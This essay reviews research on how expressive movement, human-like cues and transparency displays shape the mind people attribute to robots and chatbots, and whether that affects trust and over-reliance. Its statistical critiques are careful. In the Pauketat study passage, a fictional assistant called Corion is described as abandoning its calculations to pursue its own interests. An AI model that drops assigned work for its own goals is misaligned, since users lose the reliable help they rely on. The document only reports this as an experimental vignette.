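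Participants compared the expressive lamp to a "puppy" or a "child". One said it had "a resilient spirit", and another thought it looked as if it was having fun. They described the functional version as a "tool" and as "emotionless", yet some saw a mind in it too. When it failed to reach its target, one person thought it "seemed to struggle".

Both versions had the same lamp body, but expressive movement made it seem much more like a person or a pet, which suggests that avoiding a human form is not enough to lower attributed mind. The size of the effect is uncertain. The test statistic for the overall comparison is about what we would expect if the researchers had treated roughly 1,500 ratings from only 21 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. In the music scenario, the functional lamp did not move at all, so the comparison was between dancing and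 stillness. The statements participants rated also did not measure agency and experience separately, and someone who says a lamp has character may mean only that it is well animated.

The lamp also has more human-like features than its form suggests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that its shade and arm look like a head and neck, and they treat its camera and light as metaphorical eyes. Although the lamp has no human face, they planned human and animal gestures for it, including nodding, head-shaking and "tail wagging".

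These manners help make the lamp easy to read. Hu and colleagues note that people may recognise a nod immediately on a robot with a clear head and neck, but interpret the same movement in various ways on a more abstract form. If people understand a movement by recognising it from humans or animals, a designer may have to choose between an obvious signal and one that does not resemble a living thing.

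Signals that people learn as conventions could avoid this choice. The lamp could remind its owner to water a plant by projecting a water icon beside it, without gaze or gesture. An arrow could show that a robot is about to swing its arm to the left, for which an icon is less useful. Hu and colleagues also found that for functional tasks, such as lighting a photograph, expressive movement did not significantly affect perceived intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact. A robot that mainly does such tasks may therefore lose little by signaling its next move with an arrow.

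### Triangles with intentions

People can see intentions in a moving thing that has no head, neck or eyes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. The triangles repeatedly bump into each other, the disc goes into the rectangle, and the large triangle follows it. Later, the small triangle and the disc leave together, and the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

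Heider and Simmel asked 34 female undergraduates to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In one account, a man arrives to meet a woman, finds her with another man and fights him.

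The experimenters told another 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of people. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Forty-four more saw the film played backwards. Nearly all of them still described human actions, but their stories varied more, and one was about a prison escape. These two groups' answers are weaker evidence that people see minds spontaneously, because the experimenters asked them what kind of person each shape was.

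The 34 women's answers show that people can describe something as having intentions even if it does not look human, but not that any of the women believed a cardboard triangle could be jealous. Heider and Simmel used some human terms in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated and hard to understand. The women may have used such terms for the same reason, or they may have described the shapes as they would cartoon characters.

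A robot's movements might be more misleading than those in the film. Everyone knows that somebody made the film, whereas a robot can choose its own path around a room, so it is more plausible that "it wants to get out" is literally true. But most robots' movements don't form a story with a chase, a fight and an escape. Much of what the students saw came from how the shapes moved in relation to one another, so a robot arm stacking boxes by itself gives people less to interpret.

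### Moving machines without eyes

The closest robotic version of the triangles may be the edible stick in *Exploring the eating experience of a pneumatically-driven edible robot*. Nakata, Ban and colleagues (2024) made it from gelatin, sugar and apple juice, with no face or limbs. Pumping air into its two internal chambers in turn made the stick sway from side to side, and filling both at once made it stretch.

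Nakata and colleagues showed 315 people online videos of an edible, stick-shaped robot moving. Shimoyama and colleagues, who later gave the robot arms and eyes, report that people rated it higher for emotion, animateness and intelligence when its chambers filled one after another. Only the movement differed, so one movement can suggest more mind than another even when a robot has no eyes. A separate group ate the robot while it was either moving or still. Shimoyama and colleagues write that the movement could make people feel guilty about eating it.

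The moving stick is better evidence than the lamp that motion can raise attributed mind without a face, because nothing on the stick resembles a head. However, the experiment had no human-like robot for comparison, so it can't show whether people attribute less mind to the moving stick than to a human-like robot.

Other studies of machines without a human form are less informative. *In Good Company?* found that one such robot, Care-O-bot 3, seemed most likeable and intelligent when it moved in time with a person and least so when it stayed still. *Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction* found that people attributed more aroused and more intense emotions to a non-humanoid robot when it behaved assertively. Both results fit the idea that people attribute mental states based on motion, but likeability is not a measure of attributed mind, and someone may call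 a robot's movements "excited" because they are fast.

*Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) tested smaller changes, in the timing of a robot arm's movements. Ten people watched the arm move an object and compared variations in its timing with a baseline. They rated the arm as more intelligent if it paused longer before lifting the object, and as more animate if it withdrew faster afterwards. Only these two differences were significant at the 5% level. If the researchers compared six variations on seven ratings each, chance alone would produce about two such results. It is plausible that people read a pause as thought, but this experiment is only weak evidence that they do.

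As its title suggests, the study took its timing cues from human movement. A machine can therefore move in a human-like way without having human-like parts, and a designer who removes a robot's face may reintroduce a human-like cue by making the robot hesitate.

### A mechanical robot with expressive eyes

*Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) compared human-likeness with sociability, roughly how socially engaging a robot seems. Forty-two men played rock-paper-scissors inside a brain scanner. They believed their opponents were a woman, a humanoid robot, a small mechanical robot (the "mechanoid") and a computer, all of which they had met beforehand. During the games, they saw the same display for every opponent, and they won and lost equally often against each.

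Before and after each set of games, the men saw a video of their opponent, which most of them thought was live. The humanoid had a head, torso and arms. When it lost, it lowered its arms and shook its head or looked down. The mechanoid had a small forklift instead of arms. In one video, it pouted after losing, slammed the forklift on the table and drove in circles. The computer appeared only as a screensaver.

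Jastrzab and colleagues preregistered a prediction that activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds would rise with human-likeness, from the computer to the mechanoid, the humanoid and the woman. Several regions showed this trend. The men rated the mechanoid as more fun and competitive than the humanoid, so the researchers also tested an order with the two robots swapped. This order, which they interpret as a ranking by sociability, fitted the brain data better.

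That sounds like evidence that sociability matters more than looking human, but the comparison adds less than it seems to. The researchers tested each order by giving the opponents weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3. If *W*, *H*, *M* and *C* are the activity for the woman, the humanoid, the mechanoid and the computer, the two trends are:

human-likeness trend = 3*W* + *H* − *M* − 3*C*

sociability trend = 3*W* + *M* − *H* − 3*C*

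Subtracting the human-likeness trend from the sociability trend leaves 2(*M* − *H*), so the sociability trend is larger whenever activity is even slightly higher for the mechanoid (*M*) than for the humanoid (*H*). In the regions associated with thinking about minds, the difference between the two robots was not statistically significant. The sociability trend's better fit mostly reflects this small difference, and the researchers chose the new order after seeing how the same men had rated the robots.

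Both trends also depend heavily on the woman and the computer, which stay at opposite ends. In direct comparisons across the whole brain, neither robot produced significantly more activity than the computer. The mechanoid produced more activity than the humanoid only in the nucleus accumbens, an area associated with reward. This fits better with the mechanoid being more fun, as the study found, than with the men seeing more of a mind in it.

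Activity in the regions for thinking about minds also did not rise above its resting level, even when the men played against the woman, contrary to what Jastrzab and colleagues had expected. They suggest that people lying idle in a scanner may still think about other people, which would make rest a poor baseline. The men may also have thought less about their opponents because they could not see them during the games. In either case, the scans are weak evidence about how much mind the men attributed to either robot.

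The experiment is even less useful for judging designs without human-like cues, because the mechanoid had a more expressive face than the humanoid. The mechanoid had expressive eyes made of pixels, while the humanoid had only two lights that could flash. The mechanoid's pout and tantrum also resembled human reactions. If it did seem to have more of a mind, its eyes could be the reason, and removing its arms and torso would not have avoided the problem.

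### The same problem in other designs

In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues (2025) used a simple non-humanoid toy robot. It may also have been Cozmo, which shows animated eyes on a small screen, since the accepted manuscript's file name is "CozmoPaper".

When people do something deliberately, they tend to underestimate the time between the action and its result. Pascolini and colleagues used this effect, called temporal binding, as an implicit measure and found that it also occurs when people watch a robot act. In their second experiment, the effect was weaker among people who had first dealt with the robot in a mechanical way than among those who had first played a social game with it.

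Both groups used the same toy, so its eyes can't explain the difference between them. The result suggests that how people interact with a robot affects whether they process its actions as intended, even if it doesn't look human. But the eyes might have helped make the social game feel social, and an eyeless robot might not produce the same effect. The measure also concerns single actions, and someone could process a button press as intended without thinking that the robot can plan or control itself.

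Wording can be a human-like cue too. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2022), in *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, studied an industrial robot arm and a mobile robot that helped set a table. The arm has no face, but in its most polite version, a screen introduced it by name and added "I would be happy to set the table for you". People enjoyed the interaction more when the robots were polite. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure attributed mind, but the arm's screen used "I" and mentioned an emotion, and talk of emotions made a chatbot seem more conscious in the study by Kang and colleagues.

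Eyes also affect how people interpret a plain shape in motion. Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025), in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, put eyes on top of a cube-shaped robot that followed a computer-generated path. The robot seemed more like a live animal, and more as if it had intentions, when the eyes were on the side facing the direction of travel than when they were elsewhere. The study did not compare robots with and without eyes, but its results make it unsafe to assume that a box-shaped robot has no human-like cues. Headlights at the front of a delivery robot could have some of the same effect, even if the designer doesn't think of them as eyes.

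### Animal shapes and sounds

Many designers who avoid a human form choose an animal one, which people may already associate with feeling. Ratings of the robotic puppy Jennie suggest that an animal shape might make a robot seem less able to plan but more able to suffer. That would be a poor result for a designer who wants to keep people from worrying about the feelings of a machine that has none.

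Jennie's ratings can't show that its puppy shape was responsible, because people also knew it was a companion. The other AI systems in Ladak and colleagues' study had different jobs, and a machine for comforting people may seem more emotional than a self-driving car whatever it looks like. A better test would give the same robot, with the same job, either a furry dog's body or a plain case.

Shimoyama and colleagues came closer. Their gelatin agent kept the same body but seemed better able to feel when it made baby-like sounds than when it talked. If barking or whimpering works the same way, people may attribute more feeling to robotic pets partly because of their sounds. However, the experiment is not evidence about a purely animal design, because the sounds resembled a human baby's and the researchers had added eyes to encourage people to see the agent as something that communicates.

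Their results also show that a change in attributed mind does not always change how people expect to treat something. After each video, participants imagined having to eat the agent. Their reluctance differed between the videos, but their guilt did not significantly. Neither reaction was significantly related to how much agency or experience people attributed to the agent, even with 1,094 participants. People might react differently if they were actually about to eat a wobbling agent.

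### An experiment that could answer the question

To find out whether expressive designs that do not look human lower attributed mind, researchers would need to vary human-likeness and expressiveness separately. They could build four versions of a robot with the same size, task and abilities. Two would have a human-like face and body, and two would have a plain form without eyes or anything like a head. In each pair, one would signal its states expressively and the other would only do its task. Each participant would meet one version and rate its agency and experience.

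If the proposal is right, the expressive plain robot will receive lower ratings of mind than the expressive human-like one. Researchers should check whether people can tell what each robot is about to do, because a plain robot is of little use if nobody understands it. They should also compare the expressive plain robot with the unexpressive human-like one. If the two receive similar ratings, expressive movement has cancelled out the benefit of removing the face.

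*EmoACT* (2025) compared a basic version of an emotional robot with two expressive versions. The more expressive of the two scored higher on experience than the basic version, while the less expressive one differed from the basic version mainly on agency. This suggests that how strongly a robot expresses itself affects which kind of mind people see in it, but it does not show whether the effect would be smaller in a robot that looked less human.

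Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, varied a robot's appearance and whether people believed it controlled itself. They showed 99 students a video of either NAO, the small humanoid, or PeopleBot, which is about five feet tall and has a less human-like form. Both robots discussed college football, using the same voice and script and making comparable movements. They told half the students that the robot acted by itself and the other half that a person controlled it from another room.

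Students considered human-like traits more applicable to PeopleBot than to NAO, contrary to what Crowell and colleagues expected. The researchers suggest that NAO's small size made it seem like a toy. They had placed it on a table to bring its head level with PeopleBot's, but this may not have been enough. The result also calls for caution because students ranked 14 adjectives, such as "thoughtful", "jealous" and "agile", by how well they fitted the robot. Ranking one adjective higher pushes another down, so the rankings show which traits students thought suited each robot best, but not how much mind they attributed to it overall.

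Students also attributed more human social qualities to the robots when they thought a person was controlling them, so they may have been describing the person rather than the robot. A fair experiment would have to tell everyone the same thing about who or what controls the robot.

The table shows how far each study goes towards the full design.

| Study | Varied human-like appearance | Varied expressiveness | Measured both agency and experience |
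|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *EmoACT* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shimoyama and colleagues | No | Yes, through voice and movement | Yes |
| Crowell and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Jastrzab and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but not separately | No |
| Abubshait and Wiese | Yes | Only how reliable the gaze was | No |

The full experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. Its most informative result would be whether expressive signals have a smaller effect on a plain robot than on a human-like one. Estimating this means subtracting one difference between groups from another, which combines the random error in four averages. With *n* people per version and a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error is 2*s*/√*n*. Ratings of Kaspar's capacity to feel had a standard deviation of about 0.79 on a five-point scale. If the new ratings varied as much, 100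 people per version would give a standard error of about 0.16 and a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Kaspar's face raised ratings by only 0.41 points, so even an experiment with 400 people could detect only a fairly large difference in the signals' effect between the two kinds of robot.

### Showing how the robot makes decisions

Designers could also show people how a robot works. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested this with R5, a small robot on tracks that searches an area for people. Its program assigns a priority to each of six "drives", including roaming, avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and "sleeping" to save battery power. The researchers built a display that diagrams these drives and highlights the active parts of the program.

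They first showed a video of the robot to 45 people online, about half of whom also saw the display. They then repeated the experiment with 55 adults who watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol. In both experiments, a researcher scored people's explanations of what the robot was doing from 0 to 6 without knowing who had seen the display.

| Measure | Video only | Video and display | Real robot only | Real robot and display |
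|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display made people's explanations much more accurate. In the online experiment, it also made people more likely to say that the robot was thinking, although Wortham and colleagues had expected it to make people less likely to describe the robot in human mental terms. The difference among people who watched the real robot was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Perceived intelligence did not change significantly in either experiment.

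The display may make people more likely to say the robot is thinking, but the evidence is uncertain. With the display, 15 of 23 people said so, compared with 8 of 22 without it, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance (p = .050). The Conversation's *How to design trustworthy robot butlers* describes the group with the display as "twice as sure" that the robot was thinking, but the result was weaker with the real robot, so this is a poor guide to what a display usually does. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that understanding a robot's program doesn't reliably make people attribute less mind to it.

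Wortham and colleagues suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and are surprised by the number of decisions on the display. The labels may also have contributed. A box called "Sleep" that lights up in the diagram describes the robot in terms borrowed from living things, and the label "low-power mode" might have had a different effect.

But saying that R5 was thinking may not have been a mistake. The robot does choose among competing goals, and people who saw the display better understood how it does so. If that is what they meant by "thinking", they had good reason to attribute some agency to it. The more worrying errors were that, even with the display, some people described abilities the robot did not have. One participant with a science or engineering background thought R5 might be mapping the area in 3D and preparing to throw something into a bucket.

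The experiments did not measure whether people thought R5 could feel. People who watched it in person could choose words for their own emotions, and 12 of the 27 who saw the display chose "happy", compared with 5 of the 28 who did not see it. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people may have enjoyed having the robot's behaviour explained. The display showed that R5 had a drive to protect its motors, but not whether R5 felt anything in having that drive. Such a display can correct mistakes about what a robot is trying to do, but someone who wonders whether the robot feels pain would need a different kind of explanation.

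## Whether attributed mind leads people to trust a system

One worry about human-like cues is that they may make people attribute more mind to a machine and therefore trust it too much. For instance, someone might follow a friendly robot's medical advice because they assume it understands their illness. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes a similar argument, in which people who notice human-like cues expect human-like abilities and so consider the machine more trustworthy.

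Researchers use "trust" to mean saying that one trusts a system, following its advice, or relying on it even when it is wrong. The last is the main practical danger, since it is sensible to follow advice that is usually right.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites research in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had features unrelated to their abilities, such as a name, a gender and a voice. This fits the idea that human-like cues raise trust by leading people to attribute a mind to the system, but cues could also raise trust without doing so. A pleasant voice, for example, might just make a car more likeable or suggest that its maker pays attention to detail.

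### What makes a chatbot seem human

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied both human-likeness and trust with a working chatbot in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. They instructed the chatbot not to claim that it had a body or emotions.

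Afterwards, 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious. Average ratings of human-likeness were higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98 out of 5) than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29).

The participants also described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% mentioned whether it understood their perspective, and 23% mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. These figures are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two human raters often disagreed about how to sort them.

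Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people see a chatbot as human-like because of how it converses, not because they think it is sentient. The contrast between 75% and 0.5% suggests that many people will call a chatbot conscious if a questionnaire mentions it but would not bring it up themselves. However, the open questions were about what had prompted the impression of a human, so people may have described the smooth conversation without mentioning that they inferred a mind from it.

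### A more human-like chatbot in six countries

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They told all participants that the chatbot was a language model, and varied its design and sociability separately. In the human-like design, the chatbot had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the machine-like design, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral style. The sociable versions were warm and empathetic and asked follow-up questions, while the others kept to facts and the task.

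Compared with the machine-like, factual version, the human-like design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. The two cues together raised them by 0.39, roughly the sum of their separate effects. Ratings of six other qualities, including feelings, personality and empathy, also rose, but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

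The version with both changes significantly raised ratings of human-likeness only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although Schimmelpfennig and colleagues write that the human-like versions reliably increased anthropomorphism in all the countries. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in Egypt, India or Japan.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, exchangeable for money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled any points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly as many points to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one (Cohen's *d* = 0.002), and further tests indicated that a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations was unlikely. Their stated trust did not rise significantly either.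 They did write more messages to the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25), which could reflect trust or social habit.

The points game is an odd test of whether people trust what a chatbot tells them. The researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so anyone who believed this had a good reason to send very few points. Seeing more of a mind in the chatbot might make that goal more believable. The results for stated trust are more relevant here, because those questions included whether the chatbot's information was correct.

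Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust failed to rise because people saw the human-like versions as no more competent and no closer to sharing their goals. This is plausible, and it would also explain why giving a car a voice could raise trust in it, if the voice made the car seem more capable.

The effects also varied by country, which the averages do not show. Brazilian participants engaged more with the human-like chatbot, were more willing to use it again, saw it more as a friend and said they trusted it more. In Japan, the human-like design without the added sociability lowered stated trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the tendency to see it as a friend. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with human-like machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

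The Japanese result is surprising because *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot research, found that anthropomorphism influenced trust more strongly in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. Both findings could be right, since Japanese users who find a chatbot human-like may trust it more than those who do not, even if emojis and slang put off the average user. Some of the differences between countries may also be due to chance. The researchers compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five of those would be significant by chance alone. They describe the country results as exploratory.

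### Who takes a chatbot's advice

Colombatto and colleagues examined the link between attributed mind and trust more directly. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier.

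Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for 20 other mental states. Ten of these, such as reasoning, planning and memory, concerned intelligence, which is close to agency. The other ten, such as fear, pleasure and hope, concerned experience. The average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Among people who attributed little or no experience to it, those who rated its intelligence 10 points higher accepted about 3 percentage points more of the advice that contradicted them. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took its advice less often, but this relationship was weaker. Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT was slightly negatively correlated with taking its advice (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if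 there was a positive one.

But people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). With only a questionnaire, the researchers would have concluded that people who see a mind in a chatbot tend to trust it more. Colombatto and colleagues note that in an earlier study, too, human-likeness affected what people said about trust more than how they behaved.

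The results also suggest roughly how often people relied on wrong advice. The participants and the advice were about equally accurate, at 62.7% and 62.5%. Each question had two possible answers, so when a participant and the advice disagreed, one of them was right, and about half the time it was the advice. Participants switched in 58% of disagreements, but their accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, which implies that they switched about 60% of the time when the advice was right and 57% when it was wrong.

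People were therefore almost as willing to accept bad advice as good advice. They also became no more cautious in the second half of the task, though Colombatto and colleagues note that they did not design it to detect learning. The study does not show whether people who saw more of a mind in ChatGPT were especially likely to accept its wrong answers.

The study also cannot show that attributing intelligence to ChatGPT caused people to take its advice. Someone who likes ChatGPT may both rate it as intelligent and accept its answers. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people might consider an AI with emotions more volatile or biased, and so a worse source of facts. They think a capacity for emotion could matter more than intelligence when the advice is about a relationship. The participants who most often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but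 took less of its advice about populations. They may still take a companion's advice about their personal lives.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) surveyed 501 Chinese students for *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* and also found that trust was related to perceived intelligence. The relationship was about equally strong whether or not students saw personality and empathy in AI. But the intelligence scale included how useful and secure the AI seemed. Calling an AI secure is close to saying that you trust it, so some of this relationship comes from overlapping questions.

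If trust depends mainly on perceived intelligence, many human-like cues may do little to increase trust. The human-like chatbot seemed no more intelligent than the plain one, and a natural voice made the travel assistant Otto seem more human-like but no more intelligent.

### Describing an AI as autonomous or sentient

Researchers can test cause and effect by changing what people believe about an AI's mind. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. Some read that it was autonomous, meaning it set its own goals and could turn itself on. Others read that it was sentient and felt pleasure in a cool breeze. In two of the experiments, the researchers described Corion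 as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

People attributed more mind to Corion when it was described as sentient or autonomous. In the two experiments that tested these descriptions separately, calling it sentient raised ratings of mind by about 45 points out of 100, and calling it autonomous raised them by about 28. Each description also made people see Corion as having more of the other trait, so it is hard to suggest one without the other.

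Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI might harm people, but did not measure trust. Autonomy slightly increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience increased perceived harm in one experiment and had no significant effect in the other two. Attributing more mind to an AI can therefore make people more wary, at least when they think it has goals of its own.

Some of this wariness would be reasonable. In the autonomous version, Corion stops doing calculations because it would rather read about wind and heat, and an assistant that abandons its work is less reliable. However, the questions about harm concerned robots and AI in general, so someone may think that AI threatens future generations and still trust Corion to do their tax return.

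Pauketat and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with robots. Participants trusted robots that expressed emotions less than those that expressed moral values. Like the advice study, this suggests that seeming to have feelings is not what makes people trust a machine.

### Human-like robots and trust

The best-known summary of research on robots is a 2021 meta-analysis by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch, which covered 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. According to Haresamudram and colleagues, it found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect on people's trust in robots.

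A newer meta-analysis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a similar overall pattern, with a moderate correlation between human-like features and trust. The correlation was weaker for physical robots than for agents without a physical body, and weaker when people met the agent in person than when they dealt with it remotely.

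One possible reason is that watching a machine work gives people better evidence of its abilities than its looks or voice do. This explanation fits an earlier meta-analysis by Hancock and others, cited in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, which found that a robot's performance, including its reliability and failure rate, had the greatest influence on trust.

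These averages do not show that people trusted the robots because they saw a mind in them. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people watched videos of a robot advising a player in a shell game, and they trusted it more when it behaved warmly. Making the robot more human-like did not significantly change the effect of warmth, although the researchers thought the change might have been too small. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, 51 people worked with an industrial robot that the researchers presented in either human-like or technical terms. The human-like presentation did not raise initial trust, but it also did not make the robot seem more human-like, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would initially trust a robot more if it did seem more human-like.

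### Trust after a robot makes mistakes

Human-like cues would be most dangerous if they kept people relying on a machine that had proved unreliable, and some evidence suggests they do. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an agent make errors were slower to lose trust in it if it was human-like. Haresamudram and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted an agent more if its voice sounded as if the speaker was smiling, despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy.

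Politeness does not seem to have this effect. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested two robots without a human form on 59 engineering students in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*. A robot arm brought 30 of the students coloured cubes to arrange in a pattern, and the other 29 used a mobile robot to find letters in three rooms and form a word. Each student used a polite and a strict version of their robot, both when it worked correctly and when it made errors. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the robot and its information.

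| Behaviour of the robot | Median trust in the arm | Median trust in the mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and correct | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Strict and correct | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Polite but wrong | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| Strict and wrong | 2.50 | 4.00 |

Students trusted the robot arm far more when it was strict and correct than when it was polite but wrong. Kumar and colleagues write that both studies showed this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant for the mobile robot. Politeness did not significantly raise trust in either robot when the robot made errors.

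Politeness may even have made the arm's errors look worse, though the difference in trust between the faulty polite and faulty strict versions could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness raised students' expectations. A simpler explanation is that the two arms made different kinds of mistakes. The polite arm let students choose a cube and then brought the wrong colour, whereas the strict arm chose the cubes itself and brought them in an awkward order. Ignoring a direct request is a more obvious failure, and would probably reduce trust however polite the arm was.

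The researchers included the choice of cubes in their definition of politeness, so the experiment can't separate the effect of polite wording from that of giving users control. Kumar and colleagues also did not measure attributed mind. Their results show that politeness did little to make up for a lack of competence, but they don't show whether the students would have kept trusting a robot that seemed to have more of a mind.

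### Having the robot in the room

A robot's physical presence might affect trust separately from how human it looks. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that compare physical robots with characters on a screen or other devices. Two of these found no significant difference in trust ratings, one between a robot and its virtual counterpart and the other between a robot and a smart speaker.

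Behaviour sometimes differed even when ratings did not. In the comparison with the smart speaker, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after a failure. In healthcare, people followed a physical robot's instructions more than those on a tablet, and here they also trusted the robot more. Trust can also change over time. In the comparison with a virtual counterpart, participants tended to trust the robot more in later sessions.

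Andriella and colleagues suggest that a physical body makes people more likely to see a robot's behaviour as intentional or caring, which could make them more trusting and easier to influence. But a robot standing beside a hospital bed is also harder to ignore than a tablet, and a patient may comply to avoid awkwardness.

Zhou and her co-authors found that human-like features seem to matter less for physical robots, but physical presence may still raise trust. People might trust a robot more because it is in the room with them, and then pay more attention to what it does than to whether it has a face.

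### What trust can reveal about attributed mind

Trust can rise without any sign that people see more of a mind in the machine. The median trust rating for the strict robot arm was the highest possible when it brought the cubes in the right order, even though it did not greet the students or offer them a choice. Attributing more mind to a system also does not always make people trust it more. People gave the more human-like chatbot higher ratings for feelings but did not trust it significantly more, and describing Corion as autonomous raised both its perceived mind and people's fear of AI.

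Trust is therefore a poor sign of over-attribution. Attributed consciousness and stated trust in ChatGPT had a positive correlation of 0.25, so differences in one account for only about 6% of the differences in the other. A company that found its users trusted its chatbot a great deal would learn almost nothing about whether they thought it was conscious. The people who attributed the most feeling to ChatGPT tended to take less of its advice, so a company that looked for over-attribution among the users who follow its chatbot's advice most might be looking at the wrong people.

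Over-reliance is easier to measure because researchers can plant errors. They could give two groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers, one from a chatbot with a human-like face and the other from a chatbot without one, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted. If the face made people accept more wrong answers, it would be causing harm even if nobody thought the chatbot had a mind.
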